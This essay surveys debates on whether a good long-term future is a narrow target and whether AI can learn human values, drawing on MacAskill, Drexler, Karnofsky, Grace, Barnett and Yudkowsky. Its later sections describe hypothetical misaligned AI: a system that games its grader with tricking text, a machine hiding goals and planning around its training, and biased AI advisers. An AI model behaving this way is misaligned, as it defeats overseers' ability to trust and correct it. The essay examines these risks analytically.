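The last of the four mistakes concerns space. Nearly all the resources a civilisation could ever use lie outside the solar system, and whoever reaches a star system first may be able to defend it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks it's reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", with countries or even companies keeping whatever they take. A tiny group could then control most of the universe. Giving everyone alive at the time an equal share could also go badly, because many people have no use for a distant galaxy, and if they couldn't easily trade it, they might waste it or use it for something harmful. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of space as a nature reserve, which anyone who values a planet of flourishing lives above barren rock would consider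 an enormous waste.

People on Earth could be happy under any of these rules, because someone with a long, free and comfortable life there loses nothing she wants when a stranger wastes a galaxy. They may also have little time to object, since MacAskill expects widespread settlement to begin perhaps a few years after people realise it is coming.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible mistakes. A society might permit some suffering for the sake of autonomy while greatly underestimating how much suffering matters. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might also overlook the importance of variety and fill itself with identical lives. Some entries are stranger, such as failing to make a deal with whoever is simulating our universe, if anyone is. Trying too hard to avoid mistakes is also dangerous, because a society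 obsessed with moral error could become so meddling and fearful that it loses the openness it needs to improve.

A society's impatience can lead it to accept very large losses. Suppose that in 2100 a society begins to value each year 2% less than the year before. It will accept a benefit next year in return for losing half as much in every year from 2300 until a million years from now. If later years matter as much as earlier ones, the losses are about 500,000 times the benefit. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series, uses a similar example in which the losses begin in 2250. Even the impatient society should narrowly refuse that trade, but starting the losses slightly later fixes the example.

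### Multiplying the factors

One mistake can cost this much if the parts of value multiply instead of adding up. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they may, with happiness, autonomy and diversity among the factors, and give a simple model in which the value V depends on N of them:

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

The model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and no factor affecting another. A footnote gives an example with six factors, which score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

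Each factor has a mean of one half, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so the expected value of the future is (1/2)^N. With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.031. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, only slightly more than the mean, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

To find out how many futures are mostly great, we need the chance that the product of five factors exceeds some value v. Writing t for −ln v, it is:

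P(V > v) = 1 − v(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24)

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, and putting v = 0.24 into the formula shows that about 1.5% of futures are at least that good. This is slightly too high to count as narrow under Moorhouse and MacAskill's 1% threshold. They treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this model, but their definition elsewhere uses the 99.99th. A future at that percentile is worth about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. So whether the target is narrow by their standard in this model depends on which percentile we use.

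Moorhouse and MacAskill cite personal wealth as evidence that important things can work like this, since its distribution is roughly what we would expect if many factors multiplied together. They also describe a person who has good relationships and material comfort but suffers from severe depression. Her wellbeing might be much closer to that of a median life than to the best lives today. This seems right, but it supports a milder model than theirs. A median life is still worth a good deal, whereas in their model a factor close to zero would make her life worth almost nothing.

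### Changing the assumptions

Nobody has measured these factors, so the table compares how the answer changes across four versions of the assumptions, each with five factors.

| How the factors behave | Mean value | 99.9th percentile | Futures reaching half of that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent, each from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated, each from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
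| Averaged, independent, each from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |
| Multiplied, independent, each from 0.8 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 98% |

If we average the factors instead of multiplying them, most futures are mostly great, because a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another. If we multiply them but none can fall below 0.8, nearly all futures are mostly great. Even measured against the theoretical maximum of 1, about 86% of these futures score more than half. Moorhouse and MacAskill's result therefore depends on factors that multiply, vary separately and can fall very low.

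Some factors clearly can fall that low. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, which is the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing. On this view, a universe of beings that feel nothing would be worthless however many there were. Inequality or poor use of space may do more limited damage. In common-sense utopia, happiness and freedom are also high by definition, so only the remaining factors can do much harm. If two factors varied from 0 to 1 and the rest were perfect, about 17% of futures would reach half the value of the future at the 99.9th percentile.

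The assumption of independence is doubtful too. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely than others to think carefully about wellbeing and population. *How to Make the Future Better* discusses the extreme case in which all five factors are always equal. The mean value is then 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though the average score on each factor is still one half. Some factors could also conflict, which would make high scores on all five rarer. For example, preventing all suffering might require severe limits on freedom.

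MacAskill concludes from the correlated case that a single decision-maker who might get everything right could be better in expectation than many who will almost certainly get some things right and others wrong. He regards this as an argument against his own preference for spreading power widely, but he warns that centralised power has a terrible track record. More modestly, he suggests favouring measures that improve many factors at once, such as putting more responsible people in charge.

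Perfecting one factor in the model doubles the expected value, but how much this matters depends on the number of factors. With five, the expected value rises from about 3% of the maximum to 6%, a real gain. With a hundred, it stays below one part in 10^29, so almost everything would still be lost. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agreed that the target was narrow but questioned whether we should aim at it. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship that we should improve until it reliably moves into better waters, even if it never reaches the best place. The model gives this some support, since raising each of five factors from 0.5 to 0.8 increases their product from 0.03 to 0.33, about tenfold.

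### Futures worse than extinction

Every factor in the model is positive, so no future can score worse than extinction. But a civilisation that spread suffering animals to other planets, or mistreated trillions of digital minds, could easily be worse than an empty universe. Letting every factor go below zero wouldn't fix this, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a world that failed badly in two ways could score as good.

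A better change is to let only average wellbeing be negative, ranging, say, from −1 to 1, and treat the other factors as multipliers. Factors that make a good future better can then make a bad one worse, so a vast miserable civilisation is worse than a small miserable one. If every level of wellbeing in that range were equally likely, the average future would be no better than extinction.

Moorhouse agreed in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series doesn't discuss negative futures. He said he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them unimportant or very unlikely. MacAskill roughly estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. But he expects people to create bad things less often than they pass up chances to create good ones, so he suspects that pursuing the good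 is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* challenges a related assumption, that human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value. The possibility of negative futures means that making a civilisation larger or more powerful isn't always an improvement, but it doesn't make good futures any easier to reach.

### Mistakes according to whom?

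Nearly every item on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list is a mistake only if some disputed moral view is true. For example, ignoring digital deaths is a catastrophe if death is bad in itself, as is settling the galaxy if we should have left it alone. They say they don't mean to assume the right answers. They argue that there is often no safe option, meaning one that would be great on most reasonable moral views.

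The list is therefore more convincing as evidence of moral uncertainty than of fragility. A hedonist has no objection in principle to owning a happy digital mind or to a universe of identical lives, so she can cross those items off. Someone who cares only about freedom and comfort for those alive can cross off population size as well. Any one view probably has far fewer factors than a list drawn from many views. We may still be unable to tell which future is best, but that would not mean that only a few are good. The easygoing liberal could be right, in which case most of the supposed mistakes would make the future only slightly worse.

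Others doubt that there is a right answer. A commenter on a LessWrong post also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* wrote that people a century from now may judge our society to have been catastrophic, but that "there's no one true reference frame". MacAskill's answer to this kind of doubt is that someone who rejects objective moral facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection. The future can fall far short of those preferences too. She might discover on reflection that she is easygoing, though, and Moorhouse accepts that some easygoing views may survive the argument. For example, a person might need only her own part of the world to go well, as long as nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. He thinks this view is "not totally doomed", though less tenable than it looks.

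### Why the best can seem close

Common-sense utopia seems close to the best possible future, even if it is in fact far from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to improvements in their lives. Someone believes that her life would be almost perfect if she got a certain job. When she gets it, her life is better, but she soon thinks of many other things that need to go right. A society that reached its own idea of utopia might similarly get used to it and see how much further there was to go. If this kept happening, people would eventually realise that the best future had been much further away than they first thought.

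But the later judgement is not clearly the more accurate one. The woman may have been right about the job and have stopped appreciating what she has. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that the comparison could mislead because a treadmill leaves people wanting more, whereas the losses they worry about most might leave nobody discontented, especially if people could engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre lives. They add that judging the value of the whole future is very hard when we have so little experience or theory to go on. That is a reason to distrust both the feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal and a calculation that puts its value near zero.

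## The case that many different futures would be good enough

Easygoing liberals can appeal to a theory of what makes a society good, not just a feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal. The theory lets people decide for themselves how to spend most of their lives. *The technology of liberalism* sums it up as "to each their own sphere of freedom". Everyone has a boundary that others may not cross, for example around their body and property, and any outcome is fine as long as these boundaries are respected. The essay contrasts this with the utilitarian view that we should maximise welfare, whatever that takes. If a free and prosperous society spends most of its time on gardening and mediocre television, a utilitarian may see an enormous waste, but a liberal has no objection because people are doing what they like.

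Some liberals think freedom matters in itself. Others think people are usually the best judges of their own lives, so safe, rich and free people will mostly end up living well. On either view, a huge range of futures would be good enough, including a planet of monks or a planet of racing drivers, provided that nobody was forced to live there.

The view doesn't require human values to be simple. A liberal can agree that nobody could write down everything that makes a life worth living, and let people decide that for themselves. Whoever sets up the society only has to supply conditions that are useful for almost any life. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* uses the philosopher John Rawls's term for such conditions, primary goods, meaning things that rational people want whatever else they want. They include health, freedom of thought, a free choice of occupation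 and material wealth. MacAskill wants something similar for viatopia, the temporary state he hopes society will reach first. An easygoing liberal thinks that a society with all these things has more or less reached a good future already.

### What a thousandfold growth in resources does

People with different aims still have to share the same resources. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that this will matter much less if AI makes it possible to produce vastly more.

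Drexler imagines two parties who each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is the region of outcomes in which every party gains enormously.

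Large growth also gives a greedy party less reason to take more than an equal share. Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling adds the same amount. If total resources grow by 50%, an equal split gives a party only 41% of the utility gain it would get by taking 90% of the total, but if they grow a thousandfold, the figure is 92%. Since trying to take nearly everything might start a war, Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that the others consider reasonably fair.

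However, people with logarithmic utility don't get less greedy as they get richer. Going from half of the total to 90% always adds the same utility, ln 1.8 or about 0.59, however large the total is. A footnote to Drexler's 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, discusses this problem. Most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, but the two are equal under a logarithmic formula. Drexler answers that people should compare the options from where they stand today and decide once on the whole expansion. If the growth came in small steps and the parties argued over each one, they might quarrel as much at the end as at the beginning.

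The argument works better if wants actually run out. Suppose that a party with x units of resources is satisfied to the degree

u(x) = x / (x + 1),

where 1 means that it has everything it could ever want. One unit gets it halfway there, and no amount gets it above 1. The two parties begin with 2 units between them, and the total then grows to 2,000. The table gives the satisfaction of each.

| Shares of A and B | Before growth: A, B | After growth: A, B |
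|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.999, 0.999 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.64, 0.17 | 0.9994, 0.995 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.66, 0.02 | 0.9995, 0.95 |
| 100%, 0% | 0.67, 0 | 0.9995, 0 |

Before the growth, only an equal split gets both parties to 0.5. Afterwards, both reach 0.5 if each gets at least 0.05% of the total, and 0.9 if each gets at least 0.45%. This is a very broad target, and a party has almost nothing to gain by fighting for more. If the loser of a war gets nothing, a party that could have an equal split should fight only if its chance of winning is above 75% before the growth, or above 99.95% after it.

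But much depends on what the parties want. If each wants as many happy beings as possible, half of the resources gives it half of what it could have had, whether the total is 2 units or 2,000. If only one party wants this, it can take 99% of the resources and the other can still get 95% of what it wants.

Some wants also concern other people. Drexler discusses relative status, which growth can't provide for everyone because only one person can be the richest. He thinks growth can soften this problem, and says he is serious about a future in which billionaires build starships and the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. He calls the desire for power over others problematic and has no similar answer for it.

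Moral ideals can cause the same trouble. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who think a great future must keep recognisably human values, and others who think it must be radically different from humanity today. If these ideals apply to the whole future, neither group will be satisfied with a region of its own while the other runs the rest.

### Communities that people can leave

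Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) suggests what people might do with their shares. Nozick thought people differ so much that no single way of living would be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people form communities by agreement, move between them, and start new ones if they don't like any that exist. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, quotes a summary that calls this a "meta-utopia". The state protects individual rights and makes sure contracts are voluntary, but it doesn't decide how anyone should live.

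A few sentences are enough to describe the framework, and they leave almost everything about daily life in it unspecified. People work out how to live by trying things. A community that makes its members miserable should lose them to better ones, even if nobody can explain what was wrong with it.

Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* gives a more concrete version, which relies on technology that could run people's minds on computers. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without things like disease, hunger and racism, and another to a life of constant pleasure. The other two lead to worlds where people devote themselves to art, games and science far more ambitious than ours. In one of these, people still have the usual jealousies and disappointments, while in the other they are much calmer. People live long enough to spend two periods of 60 or 70 years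 behind each door, and anyone can design a new world and add a door to it. Karnofsky finds this arrangement somewhat plausible and satisfying, although he wouldn't say so of any of the four worlds alone.

The rules are harder to specify than they look. Before going through a door, people choose how they will reconsider. Someone might keep a pass code that takes her back at any time, or she might choose to forget that she can leave and wake up in the waiting room ten years later. To protect people who chose to forget, Karnofsky stops those who remember from reliably convincing them that the waiting room exists. So even this very permissive utopia limits what people can tell one another, and a person could spend ten years in a life without knowing she can leave it. Whether she is free during those years depends on what we mean by "voluntary", which is about as hard to define as "not the same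 experience over and over".

Karnofsky's citizens all choose their own door, but most people grow up in a community that somebody else chose. If parents can raise a child to find every other way of life disgusting, her right to leave does little to protect her. A framework that prevents this has to regulate how people bring up their children, and some communities would consider that an attack on their way of life. To survive, the framework also needs an enforcer who is strong enough to stop one community from conquering the others but doesn't use that strength to take over. So even if the framework allows an enormous variety of lives, the political arrangements that sustain it may be a fairly narrow target.

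### Why particular utopias repel people

Descriptions of utopia are often unpleasant to read, which is odd if many futures would be good. Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. Each of these features sounds like an improvement for most people, but when Karnofsky pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain.

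He thinks utopias usually sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out the conflict and difficulty that give people jokes, friendships and a sense of achievement. They sound homogeneous because it's hard to describe a world in which everyone lives differently, so writers describe one way of life, which appeals to few people and seems compulsory for the rest. They sound alien because they lack many things that we value about our present lives but can't easily name.

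This explanation assumes that values are complex. When a reader senses that something is missing, Yudkowsky could conclude that the author has left something out, while Karnofsky mainly concludes that a few pages can't describe a whole world. He points out that a description of life today might have horrified people a thousand years ago, although he thinks our world is probably much better than theirs. People have accepted large changes when the changes came gradually and different people could make different choices.

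Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people about utopias he had collected from books or written himself. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The most popular let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with others. One he had written around government scored very poorly, even though most respondents were on the political left. Single features did much better than whole utopias. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and an end to discrimination by race or gender all scored at least 4.5.

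The winning description also said that everyone was rich, happy and fulfilled, with strong friendships, so freedom may not be the only reason people liked it. But a version that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment still came third. The survey suggests that people agree about which evils to remove and prefer to choose the rest for themselves. This supports the liberal's view, but the survey measures how much people like a paragraph, and they may like an open description because each of them imagines a different world.

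### How much people say they want

Drexler's argument is strongest if ordinary people's wants have a limit. To test this, the psychologists Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine they could choose their own level of several good things (*How much is enough in a perfect world?*, 2018). They surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then repeated the survey in 27 and analysed 5,650 responses, excluding people who failed an attention check.

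Participants rated their ideal health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 to 100, and the averages were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted maximum happiness. People could also choose any IQ, and the average choice was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers at 228. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and it rose only to 120 when people imagined a pill that would keep them young. About 29% said they would take the pill and live forever.

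Ideals were lower in places the researchers called holistic, meaning those strongly influenced by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism or Hinduism. In the larger survey, people there had an average ideal of about 72 for themselves, compared with 78 elsewhere. Their median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. Respondents in Indonesia and the Philippines, which the researchers didn't class as holistic, had some of the highest ideals, which is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that people in Asia avoid the ends of a scale.

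Other surveys support the same conclusion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* reports a 2020 analysis of 13,000 people in 49 countries, only 15% of whom put their ideal happiness at the maximum. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (2025) reanalysed two studies of how satisfied people would ideally be with their lives, covering 61 countries and, according to Science in Poland's *Not everyone wants to be ‘happy’, study finds*, nearly 20,000 people. The paper concluded that societies whose members try to maximise happiness tend to be WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). If people want more happiness as their societies become richer and more educated, these moderate answers may be a poor guide to what people would want in a very rich future.

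The questions also measure something slightly different from how much is enough for people. On Hornsey and colleagues' happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who chose 75 may have wanted some sadness, for instance to grieve for a friend, and still have wanted her happy days to be as good as possible. When the same people rated their ideal society, the averages were also only a little above 70, although the items included equal opportunity and the absence of crime. Few people want any crime, so part of the shortfall probably just reflects how people use such scales.

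Money is closer to what Drexler has in mind. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. They explained in BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022) that they presented the money as a prize won by chance, so that people wouldn't lower their answers by imagining they would have to work long hours or commit crimes for it. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less. A thousandfold increase would take someone who now spends $100,000 a year to $100 million a year, which is ten times that $10 million every year.

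But between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get. They tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. Drexler's argument is weakest for people who want power over others. People who never think they have enough are also more likely to end up with a future's resources.

These surveys also asked people about their own lives. Someone who wants to live to 120 and have $10 million hasn't said whether a second galaxy full of other happy people would make the universe better. Moorhouse and MacAskill can accept that nearly everyone's personal wants are limited and still think there is no limit to how valuable the future could be.

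### Good enough or near the best

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures far below their halfway mark would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms", which is why Moorhouse warned that a low score can mislead. A liberal who says that many futures would be good enough may just mean that we should be delighted to get one of them. She disagrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill only if she means that those futures would be at least half as good as the best.

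That difference matters when people have to take risks. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Suppose that eutopia is worth 1, extinction 0, dystopia −1 and common-sense utopia c. The safe option is then worth 0.05 + 0.9c and the ambitious one 0.6, so the safe option is better if c is above about 0.61. They use 0.8 as an illustrative score for common-sense utopia on views that put a limit on value, and 0.0001 on views that don't. The safe option is therefore worth 0.77 on the first kind of view, which makes it better than the ambitious one, but only about 0.05 on the second.

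So the liberal has to claim there isn't much value left to gain beyond common-sense utopia. Drexler's argument supports this only if we measure a future by how fully people get what they want. In the table above, both parties score 0.999 after an equal split because they are almost completely satisfied. Someone who thinks people can want the wrong things will reply that both could be satisfied with lives much worse than the ones they could have had.

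### Beings who have no say

A farmed pig can't bargain like Drexler's parties, leave like the members of Nozick's communities, or answer a questionnaire like the people in the surveys, and neither can a digital mind whose owner has trained it never to complain. A future could satisfy everyone whose choices count and still be terrible for most of the beings in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the people in charge might know this was wrong and not care, or that AI advisers with biased training might help them believe digital minds were mere tools.

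The liberal can reply that her principle never allowed this. A person's freedom ends where she harms others, and those others include any pig or digital mind that can suffer. Common-sense utopia has very little animal or digital suffering, so a society that tortures digital minds hasn't reached it. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia* suggested that humans want, roughly, for all sentient beings to get to do what they want.

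Abundance also makes it easier to treat others decently. If each party in the example above, after an equal split of the 2,000 units, gave up 1% of its share to look after beings who couldn't bargain, its own satisfaction would fall by only about 0.00001. But someone would still have to want to make that small sacrifice, and the parties could be rich without knowing which beings can suffer or having a reason to find out. And if the owners of digital minds can design what those minds want, a rule that everyone should get what they want would allow the owners to create happy servants who want nothing else.

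The liberal's reply therefore raises her standard for a good enough future. Besides giving wealth and freedom to those who choose, a society must be right about who can be harmed and act on it. She can still accept that some possible people never come to exist, because they have no freedom to violate. On her view, a civilisation that stays small and leaves the other galaxies empty has wronged nobody, however much value Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has missed.

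## The case that values can be learned even if they cannot be written down

Liberals let people choose their own good life, so they don't have to describe one. Developers have to give a machine some goal, but it may be able to learn from examples what people value.

### Faces

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, compared values with faces in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). Nobody can write rules that distinguish faces from all other arrangements of shapes and colours, and someone who tried would probably forget something important, such as the nostrils. Yet by 2019, computer systems that had learned from photographs could draw realistic new faces with nostrils.

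Grace therefore thinks that Yudkowsky's examples show an unusual way for values to be "slightly different" from ours. In each, a whole value is missing, as if a person describing a face had left out the nostrils. A system that learns faces from examples tends to make other mistakes. It might make the skin too smooth or one ear slightly too large, but most people would still call the result a very good face. If learned values resemble learned faces, they would probably include consciousness, novelty and truth in roughly the right proportions.

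Grace also questions the assumption that a machine would take over the world quickly and keep its first values forever. If AI systems gradually do more of the world's work while people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence. Even if correction is too slow, she suspects that the final values might be good enough for a wondrous utopia, though not the best one that people could imagine after thousands of years of thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill could agree with all of this and still give that future a low score.

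Drawing a typical face is much easier than finding the most face-like picture possible, which weakens the comparison with faces. A system that draws typical faces stays close to the photographs it learned from, whereas a powerful agent with learned values might search for whatever outcome scores highest, which could be unlike anything in its examples. One of Grace's readers suggested testing this by finding the picture that a classifier rates as most cat-like and seeing whether it looks like a cat. When researchers search for such pictures in the simplest way, they get noise and meaningless patterns that the network responds strongly to. So a classifier can recognise nearly every real cat and still give its top score to something nobody would call a cat. Grace's optimism is most justified for systems that don't search very hard for extremes.

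Other readers argued about whether anyone could check what a machine had learned. A sceptic agreed that image models trained on richer data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he didn't expect the same for values, and he thought a match nobody could verify was useless for safety. He argued that an engineer designing the largest bridge in the world would run simulations, however many smaller bridges had stayed up. His opponent replied that his own claim was a prediction, not a guarantee, and that such predictions help people decide which problems to work on.

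A machine's concepts may not have to match ours exactly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real-world use, even on unfamiliar pictures, without classifying as people do. It suggests that AI systems with strange motivations might be similarly reliable. But it calls relying on this "extremely dangerous" when the systems are smarter than humans and could seek power over them.

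### Barnett's argument

In 2023, Matthew Barnett used the abilities of GPT-4, long since overtaken by newer models, to reassess older claims that human values would be hard to specify. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, one of the disputed texts, Yudkowsky describes someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes chosen outcomes more probable. If they ask only for their mother to be far from the centre of the building, and don't specify that she should be alive and unhurt, the device might throw her out of it.

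In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett says that researchers at MIRI expected it to be hard to produce a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and then hard to get a machine to pursue what the function rates highly. The main reason MIRI gave for expecting trouble with the function was the complexity of human values. GPT-4 could already answer ethical questions reasonably and usually did what people meant even when they worded a request badly. Barnett concluded that the function was turning out easier to produce than MIRI had expected.

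He distinguished this from a machine merely understanding human values. A machine could understand them perfectly but lie about them or say nothing, which would leave its developers with no function to use. GPT-4 gave its judgments in plain text that anyone could read and check.

He also set the standard at ordinary human judgment, not perfect moral wisdom. The essay about the burning building supports this standard, because it describes the problem as capturing all the judgments that "you would make". A neighbour with common sense would know not to throw the mother out of the building.

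Barnett proposed asking a capable model whether outcomes are good or bad and using its ratings as the reward when training another system to act. He thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction for AI of roughly human ability. He assumed that developers would solve the separate problem of getting the trained system to adopt the intended goal, and he accepted that a human-level grader might have strange bugs that a superintelligent system would exploit.

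The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what the trained system would end up wanting. It might want high ratings, or it might want to be honest and helpful. Systems with these two goals might behave identically until they read a paper containing a harmful piece of text that tricks the grader into giving it top marks. The system that wants high ratings will then produce that text, while the one that wants to be honest and helpful won't.

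### Did GPT-4 show that values are simple?

One critic complained that Barnett had made the specification look short by hiding its length. The critic argued that "Ask GPT-4 what's good" is a short instruction, but so is "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers", and nobody thinks the telephone solves much of the problem.

A defender replied that a stranger on the telephone would know little about the decision, couldn't take in all the relevant facts, and would be too slow to consult about everything. A language model built into the system could follow the system's reasoning as it went along. This is a good answer to the practical objection, but it doesn't make human values any simpler. The short instruction works only because the model already contains a detailed description of those values.

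Martin Randall, another reader, compared the size of GPT-4 with that of the human genome. On Yudkowsky's evolutionary account, human values come from the genome, so they should be less complicated than the genome. Randall put GPT-4 at about a thousand times the genome's size, so on that account it is unsurprising that human values fit inside the model. It would be surprising if a model much smaller than the genome could represent them accurately.

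Barnett's main point was that developers now had an explicit representation of human values that they could easily use, and he agreed that simplicity was secondary. He also said that he wasn't arguing against fragility, because an AI that shared every other human value but thought murder was acceptable could still be catastrophic. His argument therefore weakens the claim that values are hard to specify because they are complex, but it doesn't show that errors in the specification would be harmless.

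### Knowing values and acting on them

The people Barnett was criticising said he had misread them. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of, and that the difficulty was getting the right content into its preferences. He compared good predictions of human judgment to smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because both help with something that was never the main obstacle.

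Yudkowsky still thinks complexity matters, because an unreliable method of shaping a machine's preferences would be risky even for instilling a single yes-or-no choice, and riskier for something as complicated as human values. Rather than everyday morality, he would try to instill traits such as "low impact" and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people correct or stop the machine. He said that people don't have these values, so a model can't pick them up from ordinary human life. A reader replied that a model could learn what they are from what people write about them.

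Rob Bensinger, then also at MIRI, explained why preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A machine that reasons poorly about psychology is likely to reason poorly about chemistry or economics too, so training that improves its general ability also tends to improve its understanding of people. But a machine that cares less about human welfare needn't be any worse at predicting the economy or the movements of the stars.

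A reader, 1a3orn, replied that developers decide what training punishes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training punishes bad conduct as much as it punishes false beliefs. The feedback can also become more detailed over time, so a machine that first learns never to lie can later learn from further examples that it may lie to Nazis to protect somebody.

Bensinger answered with the example of a machine that developers train to make as many diamonds as possible. Suppose that it wants to calculate the digits of pi but believes that making diamonds will serve that goal, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It makes just as many diamonds as a machine that wants them for their own sake, so training would not favor one machine over the other. Since this problem arises even with a goal as simple as making diamonds, if Bensinger is right, it would still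 be hard to give a machine good values even if human values were very simple.

But his argument depends on a machine forming hidden goals and planning around its training, and GPT-4's good answers could not show whether such goals existed. One reader asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences without having its own. Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's understanding of the debate, accepted that language models did care about people's preferences. He worried about whether they would still care, and care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, once they were more powerful and had pursued a goal for a long time. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without extra filters, make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules.

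### What the older texts support

Both sides can find support in what MIRI wrote before 2018. MIRI's 2017 research agenda says that a system needs more than the intelligence to work out what its makers intended, because it could understand their purposes without adopting them, just as people don't adopt the purposes of natural selection. The abstract of Nate Soares's paper on value learning says much the same. The claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people is therefore wrong.

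But the same writers also said it was hard to find the right goal. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then named two critical tasks: designing a good process for learning values, and connecting the machine's search for actions to what that process had learned.

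*Value is complex and fragile*, an older introduction to these ideas, is even more favourable to Barnett. It says that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do". Somebody asking it for a cake might have to tell it not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas, but language models don't need such a list.

Bensinger has said that the cauldron example was about how hard it is to turn even a small task into a goal that a powerful machine can pursue as far as possible without doing damage. He said it was never about a machine failing to understand words. That is a reasonable reading of the talk, but it still makes choosing the goal one of the difficulties, as Barnett claimed.

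The disagreement is easier to understand if we ask when a machine could judge outcomes well. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science in general. If only a superintelligence could describe human values, its help might come too late, because a badly designed superintelligence would already be out of control. Randall thinks this changed between 2007, when he and others thought they couldn't safely extract even an approximate version of human values, and 2023, when a fairly harmless tool could do it.

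Randall didn't think this made humanity safe. He counted it as progress on about half of one item in Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect disaster.

The older texts support Barnett's narrow claim, but Soares asked why it should matter. A function that ordinary people would accept may not be safe for a superintelligence to maximise, and he doubted that GPT-4's answers were in the right form to be used that way.

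### Evidence from newer models

Psychologists have compared models' moral judgments with people's. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated. The correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), American participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the columnist's.

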